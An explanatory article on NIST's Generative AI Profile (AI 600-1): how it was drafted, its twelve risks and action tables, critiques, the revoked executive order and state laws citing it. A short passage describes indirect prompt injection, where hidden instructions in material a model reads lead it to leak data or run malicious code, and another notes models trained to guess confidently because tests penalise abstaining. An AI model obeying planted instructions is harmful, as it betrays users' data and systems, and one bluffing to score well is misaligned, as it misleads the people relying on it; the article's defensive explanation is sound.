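# NIST's Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) and the 2025 AI Action Plan

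## From the 2023 framework to the 2024 profile

NIST AI 600-1, the Generative AI Profile, is a US government guide to the risks of generative AI, which produces text, images, audio, video or other content modeled on the data it learned from. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it on July 26, 2024, as a companion to its January 2023 AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a general guide to AI risks. In its AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, the Trump administration told NIST to revise the framework and remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. That instruction does not mention the profile, so its effect on the profile depends on how the two documents are related.

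NIST is part of the Commerce Department and develops measurements, standards and technical guidance. Reuters' *US to launch working group on generative AI, address its risks* (2023) describes it as a "nonregulatory agency". Both the framework and the profile are voluntary, so a company may follow all, some or none of the guidance, and NIST cannot punish it for its choice. A legislature, another agency or a customer can still make the guidance binding by writing it into a law or contract.

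### The framework

In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to write the framework, according to the document's *Executive Summary*. The work took 18 months and drew on more than 240 organizations from industry, universities, civil society and government, by the count in NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* overview. NIST intended the framework for any sector and any use of AI.

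The framework defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how large its consequences would be, so both a minor problem that happens often and an unlikely disaster can deserve attention. The definition covers good consequences as well as bad ones, though nearly all of the guidance concerns the bad ones.

NIST described a trustworthy AI system under seven headings rather than trying to list everything that could go wrong with one. Such a system works accurately and dependably ("valid and reliable"), is safe, and withstands attacks and failures ("secure and resilient"). People can find out how it works and what its results mean ("explainable and interpretable"), and someone answers for it openly ("accountable and transparent"). It also protects privacy and is fair, which means its makers manage harmful bias. An organization is supposed to look for risks by asking where its system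 falls short of this description.

The practical part of the framework, its "Core", has four functions. "Govern" covers an organization's policies, responsibilities and culture, and applies to everything it does with AI. The other three apply to particular systems. "Map" means working out the context and the risks, "measure" means assessing them, and "manage" means deciding what to do about them and doing it. Each function has categories, which contain numbered subcategories that each state an outcome. Govern 1.1, for example, reads, "Legal and regulatory requirements involving AI are understood, managed, and documented." The organization decides how to achieve these outcomes, and a separate Playbook contains suggestions.

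### What a profile is

The framework is general, so profiles adapt its functions and subcategories to a particular setting, application or technology, taking account of the user's legal requirements, resources and tolerance for risk. NIST slides on the framework list three kinds. A use-case profile might cover hiring or fair housing. A temporal profile compares an organization's current state with the state it wants to reach. A cross-sectoral profile covers something many industries share, and the slides give large language models as an example.

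AI 600-1 is cross-sectoral because a bank, a hospital and a software company may all use the same underlying model. The final text of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) keeps the 2023 framework's wording for Govern 1.1 and adds a suggested action beneath it, GV-1.1-001, which is to align the development and use of generative AI with applicable law, including privacy and copyright law. NIST tagged the action with three of the profile's twelve risks. The rest of the profile's tables follow the same pattern, so the profile makes little sense without the framework's numbering.

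### The working group and the executive order

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the Generative AI Public Working Group on June 22, 2023, five months after the framework came out. NIST (2023) invited volunteers with technical expertise from the public and private sectors to work together online. Their first task was to gather input for a generative AI profile. They were then to support NIST's work on testing, including its part in the AI Village at the DEF CON hacking conference. Later, they were to look for ways to use generative AI on problems in health, the environment and climate change. By April 2024 the group had more than 2,500 members.

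President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, on October 30, 2023. Section 4.1(a)(i)(A) directs the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, to develop a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI. The working group had already been open for four months with that as its first goal, and NIST described the group's work as supporting the new assignment. The order thus made an existing project official, although the first sentence of the final profile describes the document as "pursuant to" the order. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

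The group concentrated on four topics:

- **Governance:** an organization's policies and oversight, including its dealings with outside suppliers.
- **Content provenance:** records of where a piece of content came from and how it has changed, for instance through watermarks or metadata.
- **Pre-deployment testing:** finding out what a system does before releasing it.
- **Incident disclosure:** reporting cases in which an AI system contributed to harm.

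NIST wrote in the profile that the suggested actions mainly address these four, and that it might add the missing AI RMF subcategories later. A subcategory's absence is therefore weak evidence that NIST thought it unimportant for generative AI, because the group may not have worked on it.

### The draft of April 2024

NIST also asked the public for information in December 2023 and combined the answers with the group's work. It released the draft profile on April 29, 2024, together with drafts on secure software development, synthetic content and international standards. *NIST Unveils Draft Guidance Reports Following Biden's AI Executive Order* (Miller, 2024) called the four drafts "substantial but incremental". The formal request for comments (NIST, 2024) set a deadline of June 2. It cited as its authority both the executive order and 15 U.S.C. 272, which sets out NIST's functions and, as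 a statute, did not depend on who was president.

The final text appeared less than eight weeks after the deadline, on the 270th day after the order, and had far fewer actions than the draft. The U.S. Department of Commerce's April press release, *Department of Commerce Announces New Actions to Implement President Biden’s Executive Order*, put the draft at 13 risks and more than 400 actions. Its July release, *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*, gives 12 risks and "just over 200 actions" for the final version, and NIST's release of the same title gives the same figures. Accounts of the final profile that cite "400 actions" are using the draft's figure. Hogan Lovells' *Mitigating Generative AI Risks*, a law firm's note on the April text, uses that figure correctly.

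The number of risks probably did not drop from 13 to 12. Hogan Lovells counted 12 in the draft, and a letter to NIST from the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), a trade group of nearly 400 companies, names all 12. The 13 in the press release looks like a mistake.

NIST changed some of the category names between the draft and the final profile. "Dangerous or Violent Recommendations" became "Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content", and "Toxicity, Bias, and Homogenization" became "Harmful Bias and Homogenization", so NIST seems to have moved hateful speech from the bias category to the violence category.

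### What commenters asked for and what they got

NIST lists about eighty submissions on the draft, from AI developers (OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon), defense contractors, banks, record labels, universities, fair-housing advocates, 14 state attorneys general and several groups concerned with catastrophic risk, including METR and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Comparing a letter with the final text shows whether NIST made a requested change, but not whether the letter caused it, since many people may have asked for the same thing.

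The clearest change was to the minimum. In the draft, NIST marked some subcategories "foundational" and told readers to treat the actions under them as a minimum. SIIA counted over 315 such actions, roughly three-quarters of the total, which was an odd minimum for a voluntary guide. One of them, on making results reproducible, included sharing data publicly or privately, which SIIA thought could create a security risk and expose valuable intellectual property. SIIA asked NIST to say plainly that not every action suits every system, and to scale the actions to the risk. Industry largely got what it wanted on this point. The introduction to the final tables has no "foundational" label, and NIST wrote there that implementation will vary with the type of risk, the system, the stage of its life and the people involved.

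It did less well at specifying who should do what. A company using a model trained by another company usually can't document the training data. SIIA wanted NIST to assign each action to the right party, and BSA (2024), another software trade group, asked for practices matched to an organization's role. The draft already warned that actions for developers might not be relevant to deployers. The final version keeps nearly the same sentence and leaves organizations to work out which actions apply to them. NIST did list relevant "AI actor tasks" under each subcategory, but it attached them to the whole group of actions and added that not every task fits every action, so a deployer still has to go through the tables line by line.

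Several commenters wanted the profile tied more closely to the framework. SIIA objected that a list of twelve risks looked like a new approach to risk, when all of them except environmental risk fitted under the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. EPIC (2024), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, wrote from a civil liberties perspective and also asked NIST to treat generative AI risks as extensions of general AI risks. PSC (2024), which represents federal contractors, also asked for alignment with the AI RMF. NIST kept its list, but the final version names the characteristics that each risk bears on. For environmental impacts, these are "accountable and transparent" and "safe". This is a sensible compromise because a reader can start from a concrete danger and still connect it to the framework.

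In *Comments of Public Knowledge*, Garcia (2024) warned NIST on behalf of the consumer advocacy group against pressing too hard on intellectual property. Garcia argued that companies will attend to copyright risk without encouragement because the law already sets damages they can estimate. They may well be too cautious, and a developer who avoids too much lawful material ends up with a narrower training set and a more biased model. The software industry group BSA similarly wanted the profile to enable the full legal use of data for training, including copyrighted data.

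The final profile met some of Garcia's requests. Garcia had asked NIST to cut or revise a passage that could imply a right to payment for the use of journalism, and the final section on intellectual property has no such passage. It does recognize fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without permission, by placing the risk where a use "is not a fair use". But NIST did not add the warning about excessive caution that Garcia most wanted. In an action on checking what a model produces, it also kept the word "plagiarized", which Garcia had wanted to replace with "copyright infringing". NIST softened that action, replacing the draft's instruction to review training data and scan outputs with a call for "reasonable measures".

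Both sides thought NIST was too confident about content provenance. SIIA argued that watermarking and similar techniques needed more time before NIST endorsed any of them. Garcia worried that provenance records can reveal sensitive information about users, and that people could use incomplete records to support mistaken copyright claims. Provenance still remained a main theme of the final text. In the appendix, NIST advised organizations to document the limits of provenance data and watch for unintended consequences for users and communities, but its discussion of provenance there does not mention privacy or free expression.

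*Without Accounting for Bias and Discrimination, AI Safety Standards Will Fall Short* (Oduro, 2024) found that halving the number of actions also made those on harmful bias less specific, including the actions on multidisciplinary expertise, involving affected people and testing for discrimination. Oduro is an analyst at Data & Society, a research institute that had commented on the draft, so this is the view of a disappointed party. The final appendix does describe focus groups, surveys and demographically diverse teams of testers, but only as general advice, and Oduro's complaint was about the loss of detail.

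In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *NIST seeks comments on draft AI guidance documents*, one commenter also criticized the draft as far too relaxed about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards from general-purpose AI, and objected to its reliance on a RAND study. The final profile still cites RAND and reports that language models gave minimal help with planning a biological attack beyond what a search engine offers. NIST limited that finding to the models available at the time of the studies. It also restricted the whole profile to risks with existing empirical evidence, setting aside speculative risks from more advanced future systems.

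NIST postponed other requests. PSC had asked it to add terms to the glossary, and Garcia had asked it to define "open source" there. The final version has no glossary, but NIST promised to develop one on its website. NIST also wrote that future revisions would add subcategories, risks and actions as the technology changed and evidence of further risks emerged.

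## What the profile says

The profile lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or worsens. A footnote offers an optional way to group them into technical faults, misuse by people, and effects on society or ecosystems, derived partly from the UK's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*.

| Risk | What it covers | Optional group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or designs for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Misuse |
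| Confabulation | False output, stated confidently, that may mislead users | Technical |
| Dangerous, violent, or hateful content | Easier production of threats, incitement and hate, or of advice on self-harm and crime | Technical |
| Data privacy | Leaks, unauthorized use or unmasking of personal data | All three |
| Environmental impacts | Harm to ecosystems from the heavy computing that models need | Societal |
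| Harmful bias and homogenization | Amplified prejudice, unequal performance between groups or languages, and outputs that are too much alike | Technical |
| Human-AI configuration | People trusting a system too much or too little, taking it for human, or growing attached to it | Misuse |
| Information integrity | Easier production of content that blurs fact, opinion and fiction, including for large deception campaigns | Misuse |
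| Information security | Easier hacking with AI's help, and attacks on AI systems themselves | Misuse |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works without permission, and exposure of trade secrets | Societal |
| Obscene, degrading, and/or abusive content | Easier production of child sexual abuse material and of nonconsensual intimate images of adults | Misuse |
| Value chain and component integration | Outside data, models or software that nobody can trace or has properly vetted | Technical |

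The grouping is rough. Human-AI configuration is listed under misuse, although a doctor who trusts a chatbot too much doesn't intend harm. The footnote also still uses the April draft's name for one category. Nothing else in the profile depends on the grouping.

### The limit to existing evidence

NIST listed only risks for which there was already evidence. It explained that some risks are unknown and others are hard to estimate, partly because developers reveal little about their training data and the science of measuring AI is immature. The list therefore has no category for a system that escapes its operators' control. The phrase "autonomous agents" occurs once, in a list of security threats.

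The evidence for the twelve risks is uneven. The evidence on abusive imagery is concrete, since a report had found hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in commonly used training datasets. Security researchers had also demonstrated indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will later read, and had used it to steal data and run malicious code. NIST begins the passage on weapons with what AI may do "in the future" and acknowledges that some of the capabilities it describes are beyond existing tools. It seems to have included a future danger if researchers had at least tested for it.

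### Confabulation

NIST uses "confabulation" for confidently stated falsehoods and for output that strays from the prompt or contradicts the system's earlier output. The usual word is "hallucination", but some commenters had objected that it treats software as a person.

NIST cites *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The explainer describes a language model as taking a prompt, calculating what is most likely to come next and producing it. That procedure has no step for checking whether the sentence is true. If a wrong date fits the pattern of a biography as well as the right one, the model may produce either, in the same fluent tone.

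NIST also cites Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which argues mathematically that better training would not remove the problem. The argument applies to "calibrated" models, whose probabilities match how often things are true. If a tenth of the facts people write down never appeared in the training text, a calibrated model has to give about a tenth of its probability to statements it has never seen. Far more of those statements are false than true (a person has one birthday and 364 plausible wrong ones), so nearly all of that tenth goes to false statements.

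*Innovation* (2026) states the result more precisely. The hallucination rate equals the "missing mass" p(U), the probability of facts absent from the training text, give or take an error of order Kn/|U|. Here n is the size of the training text, |U| is the number of unseen statements, and K describes how sparse the true facts are. The bound is uninformative when n is too large relative to |U|, but a further assumption about how the facts are distributed removes the dependence on n.

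NIST calls confabulation "a natural result" of how developers design generative models. This explains the errors better than the confidence with which models state them, since a model could express uncertainty instead. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), published a year after the profile, attributes that confidence partly to how people grade models. Most tests penalize expressions of uncertainty, so a model that guesses scores better than one that abstains, and developers optimize for the score. The paper therefore proposes changing how tests are graded.

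The harm comes when somebody acts on the output. Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting research with invented cases. NIST gives the example of a false summary of patient records that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. It also warns that a model may invent the reasoning or citations that make an answer look trustworthy. NIST did not estimate the total harm, which it considered too difficult to judge.

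### Information integrity

NIST borrowed its definition of information integrity from a 2022 White House research roadmap. The term means the "spectrum of information and associated patterns of its creation, exchange, and consumption". High-integrity information separates fact from opinion and inference, acknowledges uncertainty, and can be traced to its source. The definition is so broad that an honest but careless summary could fail to meet it.

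NIST then distinguishes two ways generative AI can damage information integrity. It makes misinformation easier to produce by accident, especially through confabulation, and disinformation easier to produce on purpose, including material aimed at particular demographic groups. The main example is a synthetic image of an explosion at the Pentagon, which spread widely in May 2023 and caused a brief drop in the stock market. The incident shows that one fake picture can have measurable effects within minutes or hours, but not how often this happens or whether such fakes make people trust genuine evidence less. The profile says only that they may reduce that trust, although this is the larger harm NIST had in mind.

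### Harmful bias and homogenization

The evidence on bias is more systematic. The studies and press investigations that NIST cites found that image generators underrepresented women, racial minorities and people with disabilities when users asked for pictures of CEOs, doctors, lawyers and judges. Some models had trouble producing an unstereotyped image even when the prompt asked for one.

Language models may also perform worse in languages other than English and in some dialects. The danger grows if users assume equal quality, since a group that relies on a poor system can end up worse off than with no system. NIST explains in a footnote that any claim of harm needs a baseline and that people disagree about when a disparity between groups is a harm in itself, so it highlighted cases in which someone is worse off than without any AI. The language example easily meets that test, but it is less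 clear that the pictures of CEOs do, since ordinary stock photographs may be just as skewed.

Homogenization is a different problem, and partly an engineering one. Many products rely on a few underlying models, so a fault in one model can affect many products at once. If many employers screen applicants with the same model, they may all reject the same people. NIST also discusses "model collapse", which developers would want to prevent even if they had no interest in fairness. It can occur when developers train a model too heavily on the output of other models. Some data points disappear from the new model's output, and training another model on that output can narrow the range further.

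### Environmental impacts

NIST cited "current estimates" that training one large language model can emit as much carbon as 300 return flights from San Francisco to New York. NIST misdescribed the figure, which comes from *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019).

Strubell and colleagues estimate that one passenger's round trip emits 1,984 pounds of carbon dioxide equivalent, and that training one large version of the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, emits 192 pounds, about a tenth as much. The figure of some 300 trips comes from their estimate of 626,155 pounds for a neural architecture search, in which a computer tries many designs to find a better one. *Counting Carbon* (2023), a survey of the field, also describes the 626,155-pound figure as including the search.

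The estimate for the search was also too high. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) found that the search had used small stand-in tasks on efficient hardware and emitted 3.2 metric tons, 88 times less than the 284 tons estimated. Most of these researchers worked at Google, which had run the search, so they had an interest in the answer but also had the measurements. They complained that the popular press had presented the search's emissions as those of training one model, a mistake NIST repeated three years later.

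The sentence is nonetheless about right for a large model, more or less by luck. Patterson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, emitted 552 tons. At their figure of 1.2 tons per passenger, that equals round trips for 460 passengers, or about three full planes.

Training is only part of the footprint. Models are also fine-tuned, which means training a finished model further to adapt it to a task. Wang, Na and colleagues (2023), in *Energy and Carbon Considerations of Fine-Tuning BERT*, point out that fine-tuning uses far less energy each time than the original training, but many more people do it, and more often. Everyday use may be the largest part of the footprint. Patterson and colleagues quote an Nvidia estimate that it makes up 80 to 90 percent of the machine-learning workload.

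NIST acknowledged that there was no agreed method for estimating these environmental impacts. Patterson and colleagues found that the choice of model, data center and processor can change the carbon footprint by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Developers rarely publish those details, which makes the footprint hard to estimate.

### How an action is laid out

The rest of the profile is mostly tables of suggested actions, grouped under the framework's subcategories. In the label MS-2.5-003, for example, "MS" stands for Measure, "2.5" is the subcategory on showing that a system is valid and reliable, and "003" marks the third action under it. The suggested action is for organizations to check the sources and citations in a system's output before and after release. A column on the right gives the risk tag, here Confabulation. A line at the foot of the table lists the kinds of work involved for the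 whole subcategory, here "Domain Experts" and "TEVV" (testing, evaluation, validation and verification).

NIST was not strict about the tags. GV-1.4-002, on acceptable-use policies, has one called "Civil Rights violations", which isn't among the twelve risks.

### A worked case

A hospital that wants to buy a model to summarize patient records for its doctors could find the steps in the profile's tables, although the profile does not walk through such an example.

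Under Govern, the hospital would set minimum performance levels and make approval depend on meeting them (GV-1.3-002). It would write quality and security requirements into the vendor's contract (GV-6.1-004) and plan and rehearse its response to a failure of the vendor's system (GV-6.2-003).

Under Map, the hospital works out what the tool is for and what could go wrong. Staff would work with experts in the field to document the expected and acceptable uses (MP-1.1-002), perhaps allowing summaries for routine appointments and forbidding them in intensive care. They would compare sample summaries with records whose contents they already know (MP-2.3-001) and let the doctors try the tool in various situations, including a crisis (MP-3.4-006).

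Under Measure, the hospital would avoid judging the tool from a few impressive examples (MS-2.5-001), trace statements in the summaries to their sources (MS-2.5-003) and observe how the tool performs on real wards (MS-4.2-002). It would also test whether the summaries are worse for some groups of patients (MS-2.11-002).

Once the tool is in use, the Manage function applies. The hospital would monitor for confabulation (MG-4.1-002), log errors and near-misses (MG-4.3-002) and report privacy breaches as health law requires (MG-4.3-003). It would already have set criteria for switching the tool off (MG-2.4-004).

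This plan is sound, but it leaves out the hardest decision, which is how many summaries may omit an allergy before the tool fails. NIST doesn't suggest a number, so the hospital has to choose one, and it needs people who can do so. *NIST releases its Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), a note by the law firm DLA Piper, warned that the profile's actions may require experience in governance, system design and testing.

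The tags can also mislead. A hospital worried about false summaries might search the tables for Confabulation and find 18 actions, none of them under Map. It would miss the most obvious safeguard, the comparison with known records, because that action is tagged only Information Integrity.

### The advice in Appendix A

Appendix A explains the reasoning behind the actions under the working group's four topics. On governance, NIST advises organizations to extend the controls they already have, such as audits, data-retention rules and whistleblower protections, and to add human review where generative AI needs it. For products from outside suppliers, it recommends checks before purchase, service agreements and a "software bill of materials" (a list of a product's components).

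The section on pre-deployment testing is the most critical of current practice. Passing a professional licensing exam does not show that a model can do the job, and results from a laboratory or a standard benchmark may not carry over to real use. NIST therefore recommends field tests, which imitate the conditions of use, and red-teaming, in which people try to make a system fail. Red teams can include experts, members of the public or both, and an AI system can assist them. When the testers are ordinary users, NIST considers large groups more effective. It also recommends analyzing any red team's results further before managers act on them.

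On content provenance, NIST advises organizations to work out where records of origin would be most useful and to study how people react to labels on AI-generated content.

No formal channel existed for reporting AI incidents, and the public databases decided case by case what to include, some of them based on the amount of media coverage. NIST suggested that organizations keep logs, share information and consider guidelines on who reports what. GV-4.3-002 proposes that incident reports include at least the system's identity, the date, a description, the impacts and the people affected.

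### How many actions address each risk

NIST gave no totals by risk. A hand count of the final tables, with each coded row counted as one action and the risk tags taken as printed, gives 212 actions: 58 under Govern, 39 under Map, 72 under Measure and 43 under Manage. This agrees with the "just over 200" that the U.S. Department of Commerce announced. Three of the risk tags come closest to the subjects of the 2025 directive.

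| Tag | Actions with this tag | Actions with this tag alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information Integrity | 73 | 24 |
| Harmful Bias and Homogenization | 57 | 13 |
| Environmental (the tables' short form) | 4 | 3 |

Many actions have several tags, so the rows overlap. More than half of the actions (118) have at least one of these three tags, and 45 of those have no other tags.

The tags are a poor guide to what the actions are about. Information Integrity is the most common tag in the profile, but the word "misinformation" occurs in only three actions, and one of those, MG-2.2-005, lacks the tag. Of the 24 actions tagged only Information Integrity, about three-quarters concern the origin and history of data or content. The bias tag is similarly unreliable. It is the only tag on MS-2.10-003, which calls for developers to verify that they have removed duplicates from their training data, and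 on GV-6.2-005, which calls for policies on redundancy for data and model weights.

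## How the profile was received and used

Some of the first reactions to the final profile came from law firms, whose clients wanted to know whether they had to act on it. The profile was voluntary, but WilmerHale's *NIST Issues New AI Risk Mitigation Guidelines And Software* (2024) advised companies that develop or use AI to review it and consider how much to adopt. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* praised the profile's "clear guidance" and suggested that companies following it might be able to rely on it against claims of negligence, bias or intellectual property infringement.

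Following the profile could plausibly help a company defend itself against a negligence claim. A court asks whether the company took reasonable care, and a well-known government guide is some evidence of what reasonable care involves. But a plaintiff can also use the profile to point out an action the company ignored. NIST probably made that argument harder when it dropped the draft's minimum set of actions.

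Supporters also valued a common vocabulary. An entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), credits the framework with providing "a common language and structure" and lists the generative AI profile among its supporting resources. A national contact point submitted the entry, so the praise may partly be the US government's assessment of its own work. The numbering seems useful because a customer and a supplier can both use MS-2.5-003 to mean the same thing. The new terms have been adopted less widely. Davis Wright Tremaine had to explain "confabulation" to its readers, and researchers still use the term "hallucination".

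### Objections to the final text

WilmerHale described the profile's suggested actions as "high-level". Its example was Manage 2.4, which covers switching off a misbehaving system. NIST advises organizations to establish criteria for deactivation and review them regularly, but it doesn't propose any criteria. American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks* called the existing federal guidelines on AI risk "generic and abstract", although it was referring mainly to the 2023 framework.

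The best defense of the profile's generality is that a guide for every industry can't set the error rate for a hospital or a bank, and that each industry can add the detail. The finance industry later did so, with 230 "control objectives" compared with the profile's 212 actions. A more specific document therefore won't help readers who find the profile too long, unless someone also sorts the items by who needs them.

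Other critics wanted legally binding duties. The privacy group EPIC, in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, regretted that Colorado had removed "important safety and testing requirements" from its AI statute, including a duty of care and mandatory risk-management programs. EPIC was writing about state law, but its complaint applies more strongly to the profile, which never imposed any duties. In NIST's defense, it has no power to impose them, and it finished a usable guide within nine months of the executive order. Colorado passed its statute in the same year as the profile but never put it into operation.

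The criticism that federal AI guidance had become political came mostly from Republicans, who first aimed it at Executive Order 14110. In their 2024 platform, they promised to repeal the order, which they said imposed radical left-wing ideas on AI. The more serious version of this objection is that a federal agency takes sides on contested questions when it defines "information integrity" or advises companies on bias, and that companies may feel pressure to follow even voluntary advice.

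NIST's definition is broad enough to worry about, but the actions under that heading are much less political than the name suggests, and many concern only provenance. Texas's Republican-controlled legislature also seems to have found the profile acceptable, since it wrote the profile into a state law in June 2025.

### The weapons assessment two years later

NIST limited the profile to risks with existing evidence, but it addressed more forward-looking questions separately. On the day it published the profile, as WilmerHale explains, the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, released draft guidelines on the misuse of the most capable models. The guidelines set seven objectives for developers, including anticipating misuse, protecting models from theft and making sure they have managed the risk before release. They don't cover bias or hallucination. NIST therefore had one document for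 organizations in general and another for the few companies building the most powerful models. This division is reasonable, but someone who reads only the profile gets a calmer picture of the risks.

Later evidence partly supports the profile's report that language models gave minimal help with planning a biological attack. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models did not significantly change how many of them completed a core set of biology tasks.

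In one respect, the trial is better evidence than NIST had, because it measured practical laboratory work and used models about a year newer than the profile. But with 153 participants, it could have missed a modest benefit, and its results for novices may not apply to people with scientific training.

By September 2026, Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers weapons that are not novel, according to *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*. This assumption is more worrying than the trial's results but compatible with them. Opus 5.5 is about a year newer than the models the novices used, and a company may treat a threshold as reached because it can't rule the danger out. The decision is better evidence of how seriously Anthropic takes the risk than of how much the model would help an actual attacker.

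NIST's finding was reasonable for the models of 2024 but is a poor guide to those of late 2026. NIST still listed weapons as a risk, but the evidence rule led it to include this reassuring finding alongside them. The finding becomes less reliable with each new generation of models until NIST updates it.

### The revocation of Executive Order 14110

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of the new administration. NIST had finished the profile six months earlier, as the order instructed, and the revocation did not withdraw it. Companies had never been legally obligated to use the profile, so no obligation lapsed. NIST also kept its statutory authority to publish guidance.

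Under the order, the Commerce Department also had to require reports from companies developing the most powerful models. That instruction required continuing work, so it ended with the order.

On January 23 Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which told officials to review what agencies had done under the old order. Where an action conflicted with the new policy of promoting American dominance in AI, agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind it, or propose doing so. This gave the administration a way to withdraw the profile, but only through a separate decision. In May 2026 the OECD entry still described the profile as one of the framework's accompanying resources.

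The revocation did remove a reason for following the profile, since a company could no longer expect the White House to approve.

### State laws

Texas and Colorado have both written NIST's work into law, in different ways, and Colorado has since taken it out.

| Law | What it cites | Version | Protection it gives | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Texas H.B. 149 (2025) | The profile, or another recognized framework | Most recent | No liability for a violation found through internal review | In force since January 1, 2026 |
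| Colorado SB 24-205 (2024) | The AI RMF and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, or an equivalent framework | Latest | A defense for companies that find and cure a violation | Never implemented |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (2026) | No NIST document | None | Usually 60 days to cure a violation, if the attorney general thinks a cure possible | Due to take effect January 1, 2027 |

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, prohibits certain intentional uses of AI, such as inciting self-harm or unlawfully discriminating against a protected group. Only the state attorney general can sue under it. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* lists the act as in force from January 1, 2026.

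A case would begin with a complaint, after which the attorney general can demand information about the system's training data, performance measures, known limitations and monitoring. A company that has followed the profile should have much of this on file. If the attorney general finds a violation, the company has 60 days to cure it, document the cure and change its internal policies. If it fails, it faces a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 for each curable violation and $80,000 to $200,000 for each one that a court considers incurable, plus daily penalties if the violation continues.

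Under section 552.105(e), a court may not hold a company liable if the company discovered the violation through feedback, through testing such as red-teaming, by following state agency guidelines, or through an internal review. The internal review counts only if the company "substantially complies" with the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognized framework, a condition that doesn't apply to violations found by red-teaming.

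It is hard to tell how much this protection is worth. The Texas Legislature's *Chapter 552. Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), the codified text, does not define substantial compliance. NIST expected organizations to choose among the actions, so a court would have to decide which actions, and how many, are enough. Many of the prohibitions also require intent, and a company that meant to break the law is unlikely to discover the violation through an internal review. The defense may help mainly where one part of a company did something the rest did not know about.

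The legislature accepted NIST's guide, but not everything in it. Under the act, a disparate impact (a worse outcome for one group) is not enough by itself to prove intent to discriminate, while the profile recommends that organizations look for such disparities whatever their cause.

Because the act refers to the "most recent version", a revision by NIST would change the Texas standard without a vote in Texas. A company that preferred the 2024 text might argue that this text still qualifies as "another" recognized framework, but the act doesn't settle this. Companies with non-generative systems would probably rely on the AI RMF itself, since the act covers all kinds of AI.

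The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) came two months before the final profile and used the AI RMF in two ways. A company deploying a high-risk system needed a risk-management program that was reasonable in light of the latest AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or a framework at least as strict as the act. A company that had broken the law could defend itself by proving that it had found and cured the violation and otherwise complied with both the AI RMF and the ISO standard, or with an accepted alternative. The wording of the Texas defense, by contrast, does not require a cure.

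The profile could still have mattered indirectly in Colorado. One accepted way to discover a violation was red-teaming as NIST defines or uses the term, and the profile contains a good deal of advice about red-teaming.

None of this was ever tried. Industry objected to the burden, x.AI sued, and the attorney general agreed to delay enforcement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*. It drops the required risk-management programs and impact assessments. Companies must instead tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them, explain bad outcomes, and offer human review where commercially reasonable.

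The new act does not mention NIST. The law blog Byte Back (2026) notes that the cure period replaces the old defense. The attorney general need not offer a chance to cure knowing or repeated violations, and the cure period expires in 2030. Companies lose a defense they could have prepared in advance, but they also have fewer duties under the new act.

The details were still unsettled in the autumn. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that final rules would arrive only shortly before the start date. The attorney general had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", which Crenshaw considered too vague to plan around. The x.AI lawsuit might have delayed the act, but on November 20 *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave the start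 date as January 1, 2027.

### The Treasury framework and company use

The Treasury Department released its Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework on February 19, 2026, together with a lexicon of AI terms. The department's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* presents both as support for the president's AI Action Plan. That plan had directed NIST to revise its own framework seven months earlier, but the Treasury still built on NIST's structure. Taft's *AI in the Crosshairs* quotes the partnership behind the Treasury framework, which described it as "industry-led", with more than 100 financial institutions taking part and input from NIST.

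The framework keeps NIST's functions, categories and subcategories and adds the 230 control objectives. Unlike the profile, it sorts its controls by stage of AI adoption, so a bank can use a questionnaire to find its stage and skip the controls meant for later ones.

The profile's own contribution is less certain. The consultancy KPMG lists "NIST AI 600-1 (AI RMF 1.0)" among the framework's references. AI 600-1 is the profile's number, but AI RMF 1.0 is the 2023 framework, so the drafters may have used either document or both.

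The Treasury framework is also voluntary. ZwillGen's *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026) calls it "soft law" and predicts that it will become a reference in bank examinations, audits and contract negotiations even where no regulator formally adopts it. If that happens, a bank may require a small software supplier to answer questions based on NIST's categories, even though no legislature has voted for those categories.

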